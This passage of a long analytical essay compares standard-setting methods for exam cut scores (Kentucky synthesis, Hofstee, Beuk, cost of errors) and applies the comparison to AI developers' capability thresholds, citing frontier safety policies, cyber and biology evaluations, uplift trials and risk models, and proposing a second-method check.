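20.9 / √3 = 12.1 points

With three methods, the 95 percent interval around 33.7 runs from below zero to about 86 percent, so it excludes few possible cut scores. Across all 18 tests, the standard deviation averages 12.9 points, so the mean of three methods typically has a standard error of about 7.5 points.

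The committees didn't adopt the average. Their elementary reading result, 57.2 percent, is 23.5 points above it and slightly above the range of the three methods. Their results also fell outside the range in elementary science, elementary practical living, and high school reading, mathematics and practical living. A weighted average of the three methods always falls within their range, so it could not have produced these six results.

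A committee might reasonably go outside the range if pupils' work convinced it that all three methods were too strict. That doesn't seem to have happened in Kentucky, because all six results are above the most lenient method's by only 0.4 to 0.7 of a percentage point. Five are just above Bookmark, and the sixth, high school mathematics, is just above contrasting groups. Most likely, the committees took the most lenient result, and the small difference comes from a detail such as rounding or a slightly different set of pupils. Linn doesn't discuss the pattern, so this is a guess from the numbers.

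Across the 18 tests, the synthesis differed from Bookmark by 5 points on average, from contrasting groups by 10 and from Jaeger-Mills by 21. It was more lenient than the average of the three methods on 16 tests and more lenient than Jaeger-Mills on all 18. Jaeger-Mills, the strictest method on most of the tests, therefore had very little influence, though the committees may have had good reasons for that. The committees didn't always stay close to Bookmark either. On the middle school science test, Bookmark would have made 50.6 percent of pupils proficient, but the committee settled on 27.3 percent, much closer to the 23.7 percent from contrasting groups.

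Linn rightly calls Kentucky an excellent example of a state taking Jaeger's advice about multiple methods seriously, but a synthesis committee is in effect a fourth panel using a fourth, loosely defined method. Its members can weigh evidence that a formula would ignore, such as the fact that a group contained only two pupils. They can also share a preference for high pass rates, in which case the three expensive studies mainly provide a lenient number for them to choose. The synthesis could be tested by giving a second committee the same three results without telling its members what the first one chose. If one committee arrived at 57 percent and the other at 35 percent, the synthesis would have added to the uncertainty it was meant to settle.

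### Hofstee's and Beuk's compromises

The methods of Hofstee and Beuk settle a different disagreement, between the score judges think candidates should need and the number of people they are willing to see fail. *A Preliminary Investigation of Three Compromise Methods for Establishing Cut-Off Scores* (Mills and Melican, 1987) explains that such methods are appealing because judgments about questions alone can be out of touch with how candidates perform, and considering candidates' results may make those judgments more realistic.

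In Hofstee's method, which Korte used for graduation tests, each judge sets a minimum and maximum for both the cut score and the failure rate. *Designing and developing an app to perform Hofstee cut-off calculations* describes these four figures. The organisers average each figure across the judges, then draw a line from the minimum cut score and maximum failure rate to the maximum cut score and minimum failure rate. The final cut score is where this line crosses the curve showing the actual failure rate at each cut score.

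*Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* gives real figures from the Korean medical licensing examination, which had 320 questions. The judges would accept cut scores from 61.4 to 70.4 percent and failure rates from 3.43 to 11.3 percent. The line between the two points is

failure rate = 11.3 − 0.874 × (cut score − 61.4)

At a cut score of 65.0 percent, or 208 questions, the Hofstee line is at 8.2 percent and the actual failure rate was 7.92 percent. At 209 questions, the line drops to 7.9 percent, so the crossing is at about 208. When the judges revised their limits, the Hofstee cut score fell to 63.8 percent, with 6.68 percent failing. Over five rounds, the yes/no Angoff cut score fell from 67.8 to 61.9 percent, so it started out stricter than the Hofstee score and ended up more lenient.

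A board can also use two earlier results as the lowest and highest cut scores in Hofstee's method, much as Korte did with Angoff ratings and contrasting groups. The judges' views about acceptable failure rates then determine where the passing score falls within that range. On the invented test, the lowest and highest cut scores would be 31 and 34. If the judges would accept failure rates from 25 to 45 percent, Hofstee's line crosses the failure curve at 31.7, so the passing score is 32.

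Suppose instead that the judges would accept no more than 30 percent failing. A cut score of 31 already fails 38 percent, and every higher score fails more, so the line misses the curve. Cizek mentions Jaeger's worry about this possibility, but the result is useful because it shows that the judges' expectations can't be met with these candidates. No formula can determine whether to accept more failures or a lower score, so the board has to decide.

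Beuk's method asks each judge for two figures, the minimum score for passing and the pass rate they expect. The organisers plot the average of each as a single point. Unless that point happens to fall on the curve of actual pass rates, they adjust both figures by following a line from the point to the curve. The line's slope is the ratio of the standard deviations of the judges' answers to the two questions, so the figure the judges disagree about more changes more.

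Suppose the three Angoff judges, with their totals of 29, 31 and 33, expect pass rates of 70, 75 and 80 percent. The averages are 31 points and 75 percent, with standard deviations of 2 points and 5 percentage points. At 31 points, only 62 percent of the invented test's candidates really pass. Beuk's line lowers the cut score by 2 points for every 5 percentage points it takes off the expected pass rate:

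cut score = 31 − 2k and pass rate = 75 − 5k

The actual pass rate at 29 points is 70 percent, which fits k = 1, so the compromise cut score is 29. If the judges had expected pass rates of 74, 75 and 76 percent, their closer agreement would have lowered the cut score to about 28. If they had expected 65, 75 and 85 percent, it would have been nearly 30.

A board that used Beuk's method to choose between 31 and 34 would end up with 29, below both. The method isn't a neutral way to choose between two earlier results, because it adds a third opinion about how many people ought to pass. It also gives more weight to whatever the judges agree on, and they may agree on a pass rate only because they all remember last year's.

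Both compromises depend on who takes the test. If next year's candidates are weaker, more of them fail at every possible cut score, and the chosen cut score goes down. *Modifying Hofstee standard setting for assessments that vary in difficulty* defends this kind of flexibility for university examinations, arguing that exams vary in difficulty much more than year groups vary in ability. The defence is much weaker for a licence, because the public has an interest in keeping the standard the same when candidates are weaker.

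Hofstee's limits can be used more cautiously, as a check. *Possibility of using the yes/no Angoff method as a substitute* describes a two-step process in which the panel sets a cut score by Angoff or Ebel and the organisers then see whether it is within the acceptable limits. The Korean Angoff result of 61.9 percent is inside the revised range of 60.6 to 66.7. Its failure rate must be below 6.68 percent, because a lower cut score can't fail more people, so the organisers would only need to check that the rate is at least 3.43 percent.

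### What each mistake costs

None of these rules accounts for the harm that wrong decisions cause. Yet once a board has a range of possible cut scores, the relative harm of wrongly passing and wrongly failing people is often the best reason for choosing one end of it.

Take the licensing examination. Out of every 100 candidates, 12 pass at 55 percent and fail at 59, and the board's choice makes no difference to the other 88. Call the competent share of these 12 candidates q, and suppose that passing an incompetent candidate does c times as much harm as failing a competent one. Passing all 12 does harm in proportion to c(1 − q), and failing all 12 does harm in proportion to q. This leads to the same threshold as in the contrasting-groups method, so the lower cut score is better when

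q > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong pass is three times as bad as a wrong fail, at least 9 of the 12 would have to be competent to justify the lower score. If it is only half as bad, perhaps because new practitioners work under supervision for a year, 4 would be enough.

The board can investigate this question instead of arguing about methods. It could ask supervisors or training programmes about candidates who scored between 55 and 59 percent, without revealing their scores. This study would be much smaller than a full contrasting-groups exercise and would cover exactly the candidates whose results are in dispute.

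When the board can choose any score within the range, the contrasting-groups formula from the invented test gives a best cut score of 34 + 3 × ln c:

| Harm of a wrong pass compared with a wrong fail | Best cut score | Choice within 31 to 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as great | 36.1 | 34 |
| Equal | 34.0 | 34 |
| Half as great | 31.9 | 32 |
| A third as great | 30.7 | 31 |

These figures assume that the contrasting-groups judges sorted people correctly. A board that fully believed this would have no reason to stop at 34 when the formula gives 36, and no reason to consider the Angoff result. Staying within the range makes sense only if the board thinks both panels' ideas of competence deserve some weight.

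Zieky and Perie say that whether it is worse to pass someone who should fail or to fail someone who should pass is a matter of values, and that reasonable people will disagree. A technical rule can easily hide this disagreement. Jaeger's method collects judgments from several groups, such as teachers and employers, and takes the lowest of the groups' medians. Cizek points out that this rule makes an unstated assumption about the two mistakes. Always taking the lowest median makes sense if wrongly failing people is the greater worry. Pennsylvania's extra quarter of a standard error instead raises the cut score, which guards against wrongly passing people. According to Zwerling, the department's only explanation was that it wanted to set the bar high.

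The harm done by wrongly failing a candidate also depends on what else the candidate has to pass. Pennsylvania planned to put a special seal on the diplomas of pupils who were proficient in reading, writing and mathematics. In the four districts Zwerling studied, 64.2 percent of pupils were proficient in grade 11 reading and 56.4 percent in mathematics, but only 43.2 percent were proficient in both, even without counting writing. A board that chooses the strict end of the range on every test is much stricter overall than it may realise.

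A limited budget can also be a legitimate reason to choose a lower cut score. Zwerling quotes Daniel Lewis, who directed Pennsylvania's standard-setting studies. Lewis writes that if every pupil below the cut score must get extra teaching and the state can't afford it, the state needs either more money or a lower cut score, and it can say so publicly.

### Choosing the rule before seeing the scores

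Davis-Becker and Buckendahl warn that policymakers who don't understand the results tend to fall back on familiar numbers, such as a cut score near 70 percent or a pass rate that feels right. A range makes this easier because the familiar number may well fall inside it, and the board can then truthfully say that its experts supported that number.

The usual remedy is to fix the rule before any panel meets, because its numbers are much easier to debate honestly while nobody knows whom they will help. For the 50-question test, a workable rule might set the passing score at the average of the Angoff and contrasting-groups results, rounded up. A contrasting-groups result wouldn't count if judges sorted fewer than 100 candidates. If the two results were more than six points apart, the board would pay for a second panel with each method before deciding. The board would treat wrong passes and wrong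 fails as equally harmful, and any departure from the rule would need a written reason.

This also answers much of the objection to weights fixed in advance, because the board only has to say what it will do if one of the methods works badly, which it can do without knowing how well each will work.

A fixed rule stops the board from trying out five rules on the same results and keeping the one it likes, but the board can still aim for a result earlier on. Older studies show that Nedelsky's method usually gives low cut scores, so choosing it as one of two methods favours a lenient result. The choice of judges matters just as much, as North Carolina found when its panels came from different occupations. Organisers can also show a panel the pass rates and let it steer towards a comfortable one, and the rule will then include the resulting cut score in the average.

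A rule also cannot bind the authority that makes the final decision. A school board or licensing body may reject a recommendation, and sometimes it should, because a rule set in advance can turn out to be foolish. For example, if Pennsylvania had promised to give its two methods equal weight, the two pupils would have counted just as much.

Zieky and Perie advise organisers to document everything as though someone will have to reconstruct and defend it long after the participants have forgotten the details. The authority can do this by recording, for each cut score, the result of every method, the number of judges and candidates each result was based on, the score the rule produced, the score the board adopted, and the reason for any difference between those two scores. Pennsylvania's board adopted its cut scores in May 2001, but the education department did not receive the technical reports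 until that September. Those reports showed how few pupils the borderline group results in reading were based on.

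## Disagreement among the methods behind AI capability thresholds

AI developers now face a version of the licensing board's problem. Many have promised to add safeguards, or to stop, once a system can do certain dangerous things, and somebody has to decide which test results show that it can. The level of ability that triggers the response is called an AI capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve developers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found capability thresholds in nine of them.

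OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends the safeguards. The second version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) still describes it as the foundation of the company's approach. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1, from April 2026, adds Tracked Capability Levels to catch less extreme risks sooner. Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, reached version 3.2 in the same month.

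The wording of an AI capability threshold is a performance standard, and the test result that triggers action is a cut score. The main difference from a licensing examination is that a "pass" on a capability test is a cause for concern.

### From a description to a trigger

OpenAI's High threshold for biology refers to "meaningful" help for novices. No test measures meaningfulness directly, so developers judge it from several kinds of evidence.

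One method is expert judgment, in which specialists look at a model's test results, or try the model themselves, and say whether it fits the threshold's description. OpenAI cited both test results and expert assessments when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a model later than GPT-5.6-Sol. A combined verdict like this doesn't show what the experts would have concluded without the tests, or what the test results alone would have supported.

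Another method is a human baseline. Experts take the same benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing AI systems) as the model, and their score becomes the cut score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, experts average about 22 percent, and the best model that Anterola and colleagues list scored about 52 percent. The baseline depends on who the experts are and how long they get. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no help from colleagues. Laboratories don't usually solve hard problems under those conditions.

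In an uplift trial, researchers give some people access to AI, withhold it from others, and compare the two groups' results. Somebody has to choose how large a difference counts. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic used a doubling of scores as a warning signal in its trials. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and participants with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. These trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so 1.97 can't really be distinguished from 2.

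Risk models go a step further and estimate harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that company thresholds apply to what a model can do, which is only the source of the risk. Their method starts with a specific scenario, such as a type of cyberattack, and estimates how much harm it would cause without AI. Experts then estimate how each part of the scenario would change if a model could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. Multiplying the parts together gives

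expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

A regulator could set the cut score by choosing a limit on expected harm and working backwards to the benchmark score at which a model would exceed that limit.

A developer also needs a rule for doubtful cases. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its High threshold for biology, but treated the model as High anyway. This makes sense if missing a dangerous capability is much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards. If it is 19 times as bad, a 5 percent chance that the model has crossed the threshold is enough to justify safeguards. As with passing scores, the right choice depends on the relative harm of the two mistakes. Two companies with identical threshold wording and test results could therefore still act differently, if one waits for proof that a model is dangerous and the other adds safeguards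 unless the danger is ruled out.

### Different standards

When companies reach different verdicts, they may have set different standards, like the three test publishers who each meant something different by "proficient". The difference is method variance only if the companies used different methods to express the same standard as a cut score.

Anterola and colleagues set out the wording of three companies' thresholds, using version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. In shortened form, they are:

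| Company | Cyber threshold | Lower biological threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
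| Anthropic | None since version 3.0 (February 2026) | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using weapons with catastrophic potential |

The first two cyber thresholds describe roughly the same danger, but OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a model can meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's.

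Their risk model helps show why. They estimate that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, if offered to the public, would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cyberattacks. If "severe scale" meant $1 billion a year, the same model would fall below that limit if safeguards cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release would give them. It would still count as High because its abilities would be unchanged. The dollar figures depend on the paper's assumptions, including a baseline for global cybercrime that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, but the difference between the two kinds of threshold doesn't depend on those figures.

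Two models released in April 2026 were treated differently under their developers' policies. Both were tested on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High and introduced the required safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, and Anterola and colleagues judge that it also met OpenAI's definition of High, but no cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy required precautions. The difference lies in the companies' standards, since both models passed the same point on the same test.

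To give every company the same minimum, Anterola and colleagues propose extra safeguards for any model that can complete the attack at all, given a fixed computing budget and number of attempts. They prefer this to a figure such as 5 percent because nobody has to defend the exact number. The safeguards would apply when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. With the type of interval they chose (Clopper–Pearson), a single success meets this condition, so the result can still depend on one lucky attempt, which the condition was meant to prevent. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent has a 40 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so two runs of the same test would give different results nearly half the time.

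Test results also depend on the computing budget. Models got up to 59 percent further when their budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text they process). A threshold that doesn't specify the budget has the same weakness as a Bookmark cut score that doesn't specify the response probability.

For AI that speeds up AI research, the paper derives from the companies' wording a shared threshold of progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. In biology, it finds that the lower thresholds are similar enough to harmonise in principle, but that no existing test is good enough to supply the cut score.

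The companies' verdicts on biological risk still differ. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold in May 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High, while Google DeepMind judged in November that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its level. The model, the test, the exact wording and the burden of proof all changed between verdicts, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from method. Studies that use one panel per method have the same problem, but with fewer things changing at once.

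Even a single company can get two answers from one standard. Anthropic's upper biological threshold concerns "significant help" to expert-backed teams making weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic conceded that many models already give significant help if the phrase is read literally. It said that this reading misses the risk it had in mind, concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, and expected to revise the wording. A better test would not have settled the question, because the disagreement was over what the threshold meant.

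### Nine experts and five simulated ones

A study from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, comes closer to comparing methods on one question. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack. For one, ransomware attacks on small businesses, they collected estimates from both human experts and a language model simulating experts.

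Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists approached agreed to take part. They estimated quantities such as the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the damage per attack and the chance of success at each stage. They made these estimates for AI systems able to solve progressively harder benchmark tasks. For each estimate they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again.

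The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. This is partly because a probability can't go above 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The rest probably reflects real doubt about what solving a very hard benchmark task implies for crime.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance and width ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty. These are differences among judges using one method, not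 method variance, but with a panel of nine they leave any single cut score fairly uncertain.

For the simulated panel, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five descriptions of cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70 percent. The estimated increase in total risk was also much smaller, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

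Multiplication explains how moderate disagreements could produce such a large one. The number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack all multiply together. If the simulated experts put each of these 54 percent lower, the product is

0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 ≈ 0.10

or about a tenth of the human figure. The choice of average matters as well. The humans' estimates of total risk were so skewed that their mean lay above the middle half of the distribution, so a comparison of medians would probably have shown a smaller gap.

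Neither panel set a threshold, but the following invented numbers show what would happen if a regulator used the panels' estimates to set one. Suppose the limit is a fivefold increase in expected losses. For five tasks of rising difficulty, the human experts expect increases of 2, 3, 6, 12 and 25 times, and the simulated experts expect 1.3, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 times. The human experts' estimates would put the threshold at the third task, while the simulated experts' estimates would give no threshold because they never reach the limit.

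This gap cannot be attributed to method alone, because the panels differed in other ways. The simulated panel was one language model, which had no workshop and estimated only once. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which Murray and colleagues suspect may have encouraged them to raise their estimates steadily from task to task. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, even though the instructions said the imagined AI could do all the easier ones too. Their estimates also varied less than the human experts' did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because one model produced all five opinions.

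The study used two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws for a model to detect, exploit or patch. The human experts' estimates rose more steeply from the easiest task to the hardest on BountyBench than on Cybench. A rule such as "act when a model solves the third of the five tasks" could therefore mean quite different increases in risk on the two benchmarks.

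Here too the cause is uncertain. The researchers tied each part of the risk model to only one benchmark, so no expert estimated the same quantity from both. The BountyBench tasks may also have covered a wider range of difficulty. At the time, the best system solved 12.5 percent of BountyBench, compared with 55 percent of Cybench. Anterola and colleagues report that the best result on Cybench was about 93 percent by mid-2026. They rejected Cybench as an indicator because of that score, which is too close to the maximum to distinguish a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one.

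### Benchmarks, forecasts and a laboratory trial

Biology is the clearest recent case of different kinds of evidence supporting different conclusions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). By the standard of a human baseline, the model had expert-level ability, but the test did not measure how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory.

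*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants had eight weeks in a real laboratory, divided into 39 four-hour sessions. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who assessed their work didn't know who had access to the models.

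The main measure was the share of people who completed three core tasks. Of the 77 with AI, 4 succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

Experts had expected quite different results. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Zhang and colleagues had found a large benefit from AI on biology tasks done at a computer.

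| Evidence | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-based tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | – | – | 4.2 |
| Forecast of the laboratory trial, all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Forecast by superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Forecast by virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Each forecast ratio compares two medians, so it isn't necessarily the ratio a typical forecaster had in mind. The virologists' forecasts were by far the furthest from the actual success rates, but they implied the smallest relative benefit from AI, which was closest to what the trial found. Whether the virologists did worst therefore depends on whether one compares percentage points or ratios, as the ranking does with cut scores. The differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

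The forecast that 27 percent of people with AI could complete the tasks was plainly too high, because at that rate a result as low as the trial's 4 out of 77 would almost never happen. The relative benefit of AI is much less certain. The 95 percent interval for the trial's ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.3 implied by the forecasts. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

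Other results from the trial modestly favour AI. On one core task, growing cells, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without. A statistical model that pooled all five of the trial's tasks, fitted after the results were known, gave a typical benefit of 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. A board that looked only at the finished sequence would miss these differences, but looking only at the steps might lead it to conclude that AI had already made beginners competent.

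Zhang and colleagues' result is hard to dismiss, but their study had a different design. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 people with technical backgrounds mostly did one task each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts working without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. A few participants found some of the questions online, and everyone knew which condition they were in, but neither problem seems large enough to explain a fourfold difference.

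The same study makes a sharper comparison by keeping the questions the same, and it found that models working alone often did better than beginners using models. A developer who tested only the model would therefore often get a higher score than one who tested beginners with the model. Which score is more relevant depends on whether the threshold concerns what a model can do or how much it helps someone, and OpenAI's biological threshold concerns how much it helps.

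### Why the answers differed

Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks make the models look better than they are because experts write the questions. A beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and heavier use of AI did not predict success on the cell-growing task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn from a video than from written instructions.

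*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on missing hands-on skill as the natural explanation for the failures. The researchers re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for one task, in which people had to choose materials and a method before starting the practical work. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials and only 12 of them had succeeded, a rate of 21 percent. But many of the 56 had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, which raises the success rate at the bench to 41 percent.

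That figure may be too optimistic for everyone else, because the people who chose correctly were perhaps more capable to begin with. Still, much of the failure came from planning, where the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The trial's result therefore partly reflects the abilities of mid-2025 models, and a repeat with newer models might well find a larger benefit.

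METR, which took part in the trial, treats it as strong evidence that the risk in 2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. It also warns that trials can underestimate a model's usefulness, because participants may be slow to learn to use it and others may later build better tools around it. METR's reading seems right to me, especially given how few people finished. A null result from a small trial should lower a risk estimate, but not to anywhere near zero.

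When 65 of the forecasters answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Asked to imagine a future laboratory trial in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without, they put the risk at 0.7 percent. A fivefold increase in the success rate roughly doubled the estimated risk, so the models that cross a threshold based on uplift could easily differ from those that cross one based on risk.

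These conflicts differ from the gap between Angoff and contrasting groups, which are two methods of setting cut scores on a single test. The virology benchmark, the computer-based study and the laboratory trial are three separate tests, so their results could differ even if everyone agreed on how to set a cut score. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to a novice is meaningful, so the laboratory trial had no agreed cut score.

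If the cut score were 2, the figure Anthropic used for a different kind of trial, the computer-based study's ratio would be well above it. The laboratory trial's ratio would be well below it, but its interval extends past 2, so the trial can't rule out that much help. If the cut score were 3, the laboratory result would be clearly below it. The computer-based ratio would still be above it, but its interval would include values below 3.

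### Has anyone set the same threshold twice?

None of the studies discussed here compares two standard-setting methods on the same AI capability threshold, though an example may exist elsewhere. Anterola and colleagues compare standards, Murray and colleagues compare estimates of risk, and the biology studies compare tests.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to compare two proposals. One estimates the harm from selected scenarios, as SaferAI does. The other sets risk thresholds with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that people can update as evidence arrives. The paper discusses the assumptions and strengths of each but does not build a risk model for any particular danger, so it does not produce two thresholds to compare.

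They also report that experts do not agree on the best current method, although the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling. Two developers could presumably follow the Code in good faith, start from the same description of an unacceptable risk and arrive at different triggers. Methods given the same standard have often produced very different cut scores on educational tests, but no one has yet measured how much the results differ for AI thresholds.

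## Checking an AI capability threshold with a second method

A developer that has set an AI capability threshold with one expert procedure can set it again with a different method to see how much the result depends on the procedure. The check proposed here borrows from testing practice, and AI evaluators already do parts of it, though usually not to compare methods. It has five steps: put the standard into words, choose a second method that uses a different kind of judgment, have separate experts use it, decide in advance how to handle a gap between the two cut scores, and publish both scores.

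### Putting the standard into words

Both methods must start from the same description of a dangerous system. For a cyber threshold, this might be a system that can break into the network of a small company with ordinary defences in at least half of its attempts, without human help and for less than $1,000 of computing per attempt. If the developer leaves out the success rate or the budget, each group of experts will supply its own, and the two cut scores will reflect different standards.

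Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) suggest in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that a threshold should be worded so that experts who look at a system's results are able to agree on whether it has passed. Any arguments about this should happen while evaluators are designing the test. A developer could check the wording by describing ten imaginary systems to a few outside specialists and asking which ones meet the standard. If they disagree about four of the ten, the wording needs more work.

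Companies have found this step difficult. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic gave a precise figure for its highest AI research threshold but did not explain how it would measure it, and gave no figures for its other thresholds. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that pre-set capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

### Two methods for the same tasks

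Suppose the developer has a test of 100 hacking tasks. In an Angoff-type method, a panel of security specialists estimates the probability that a system only just meeting the description would complete each task. Picturing a borderline system is probably harder than picturing a borderline candidate, because the specialists may never have used a system at that level.

For a contrasting-groups method, the developer recruits people. Other specialists look at each person's work history, without seeing any test scores, and decide whether that person could carry out the attack in the description. Everyone then attempts the 100 tasks. If the capable group completes 74 tasks on average and the other group completes 50, and the groups are equal in size and spread, the cut score is

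(74 + 50) / 2 = 62

Although the threshold is about AI models, developers would need to sort people, because the threshold should be in force before any model has the capability. Until then, a capable group of models would be empty, whereas some people can already break into a company's network. For biological weapons, developers can't responsibly recruit a capable group, so they would have to sort people by their skill at harmless laboratory work that uses similar techniques.

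The people and the models need to take the same version of the test. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test when they had to pick one correct answer per question. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that SecureBio, which developed the test, later had both models identify every correct answer. On this harder version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. A cut score of 40 percent would pass both models on the easier version but only o3 on the harder one.

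*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes three kinds of assessment: comparing a new model with older ones the developer considers safe enough, testing for a skill whose absence holds attackers back, and simulating a large part of an attack. Developers sometimes run these in parallel, or use one to check the assumptions behind another. But each kind generally uses its own tests, so a disagreement could come from the tests or from the cut scores. Setting both cut scores on the same 100 tasks rules out the tests as the cause.

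A risk model could in principle also supply a cut score, but Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their model's exact numbers at this stage.

### Separate experts and a rule for the gap

The specialists who sort people into groups should not also sit on the panel, and neither they nor the panelists should know how the developer's newest model scored. Someone who knows that the model completed 49 tasks also knows that a cut score of 45 would delay its release and a cut score of 50 would not.

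Some separation of this kind already exists. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping assessment teams apart from development teams. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. An outside review is useful, but a reviewer who starts from the company's conclusion may be reluctant to move far from it. A second group that sets its own cut score has no earlier number to defend or reject.

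The closest existing practice to fixing the interpretation in advance is STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria, developed with feedback from 23 outside experts. To get full credit on one criterion, a developer must state which score ranges would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, justify them, and disclose whether it chose them before or after running the test. McCaslin and colleagues recommend choosing them before, but they grade only the quality of the reporting, so a developer that discloses choosing its ranges afterwards can still get full credit.

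Another criterion is what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer registered this beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. In an invented example, a developer sends government institutes in Britain and the United States a list of five conditions before testing, and will raise the model's risk rating if at least three conditions hold.

Reed and colleagues checked three model reports from spring 2025, before STREAM appeared, and found that none stated what would have overturned its conclusions. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI had internal thresholds that it treated as indicative. Reed and colleagues would like developers to publish in advance the kind of results that would signal a substantial rise in risk. They do not insist on binding thresholds, because a developer may have good reasons to weigh all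 the evidence together.

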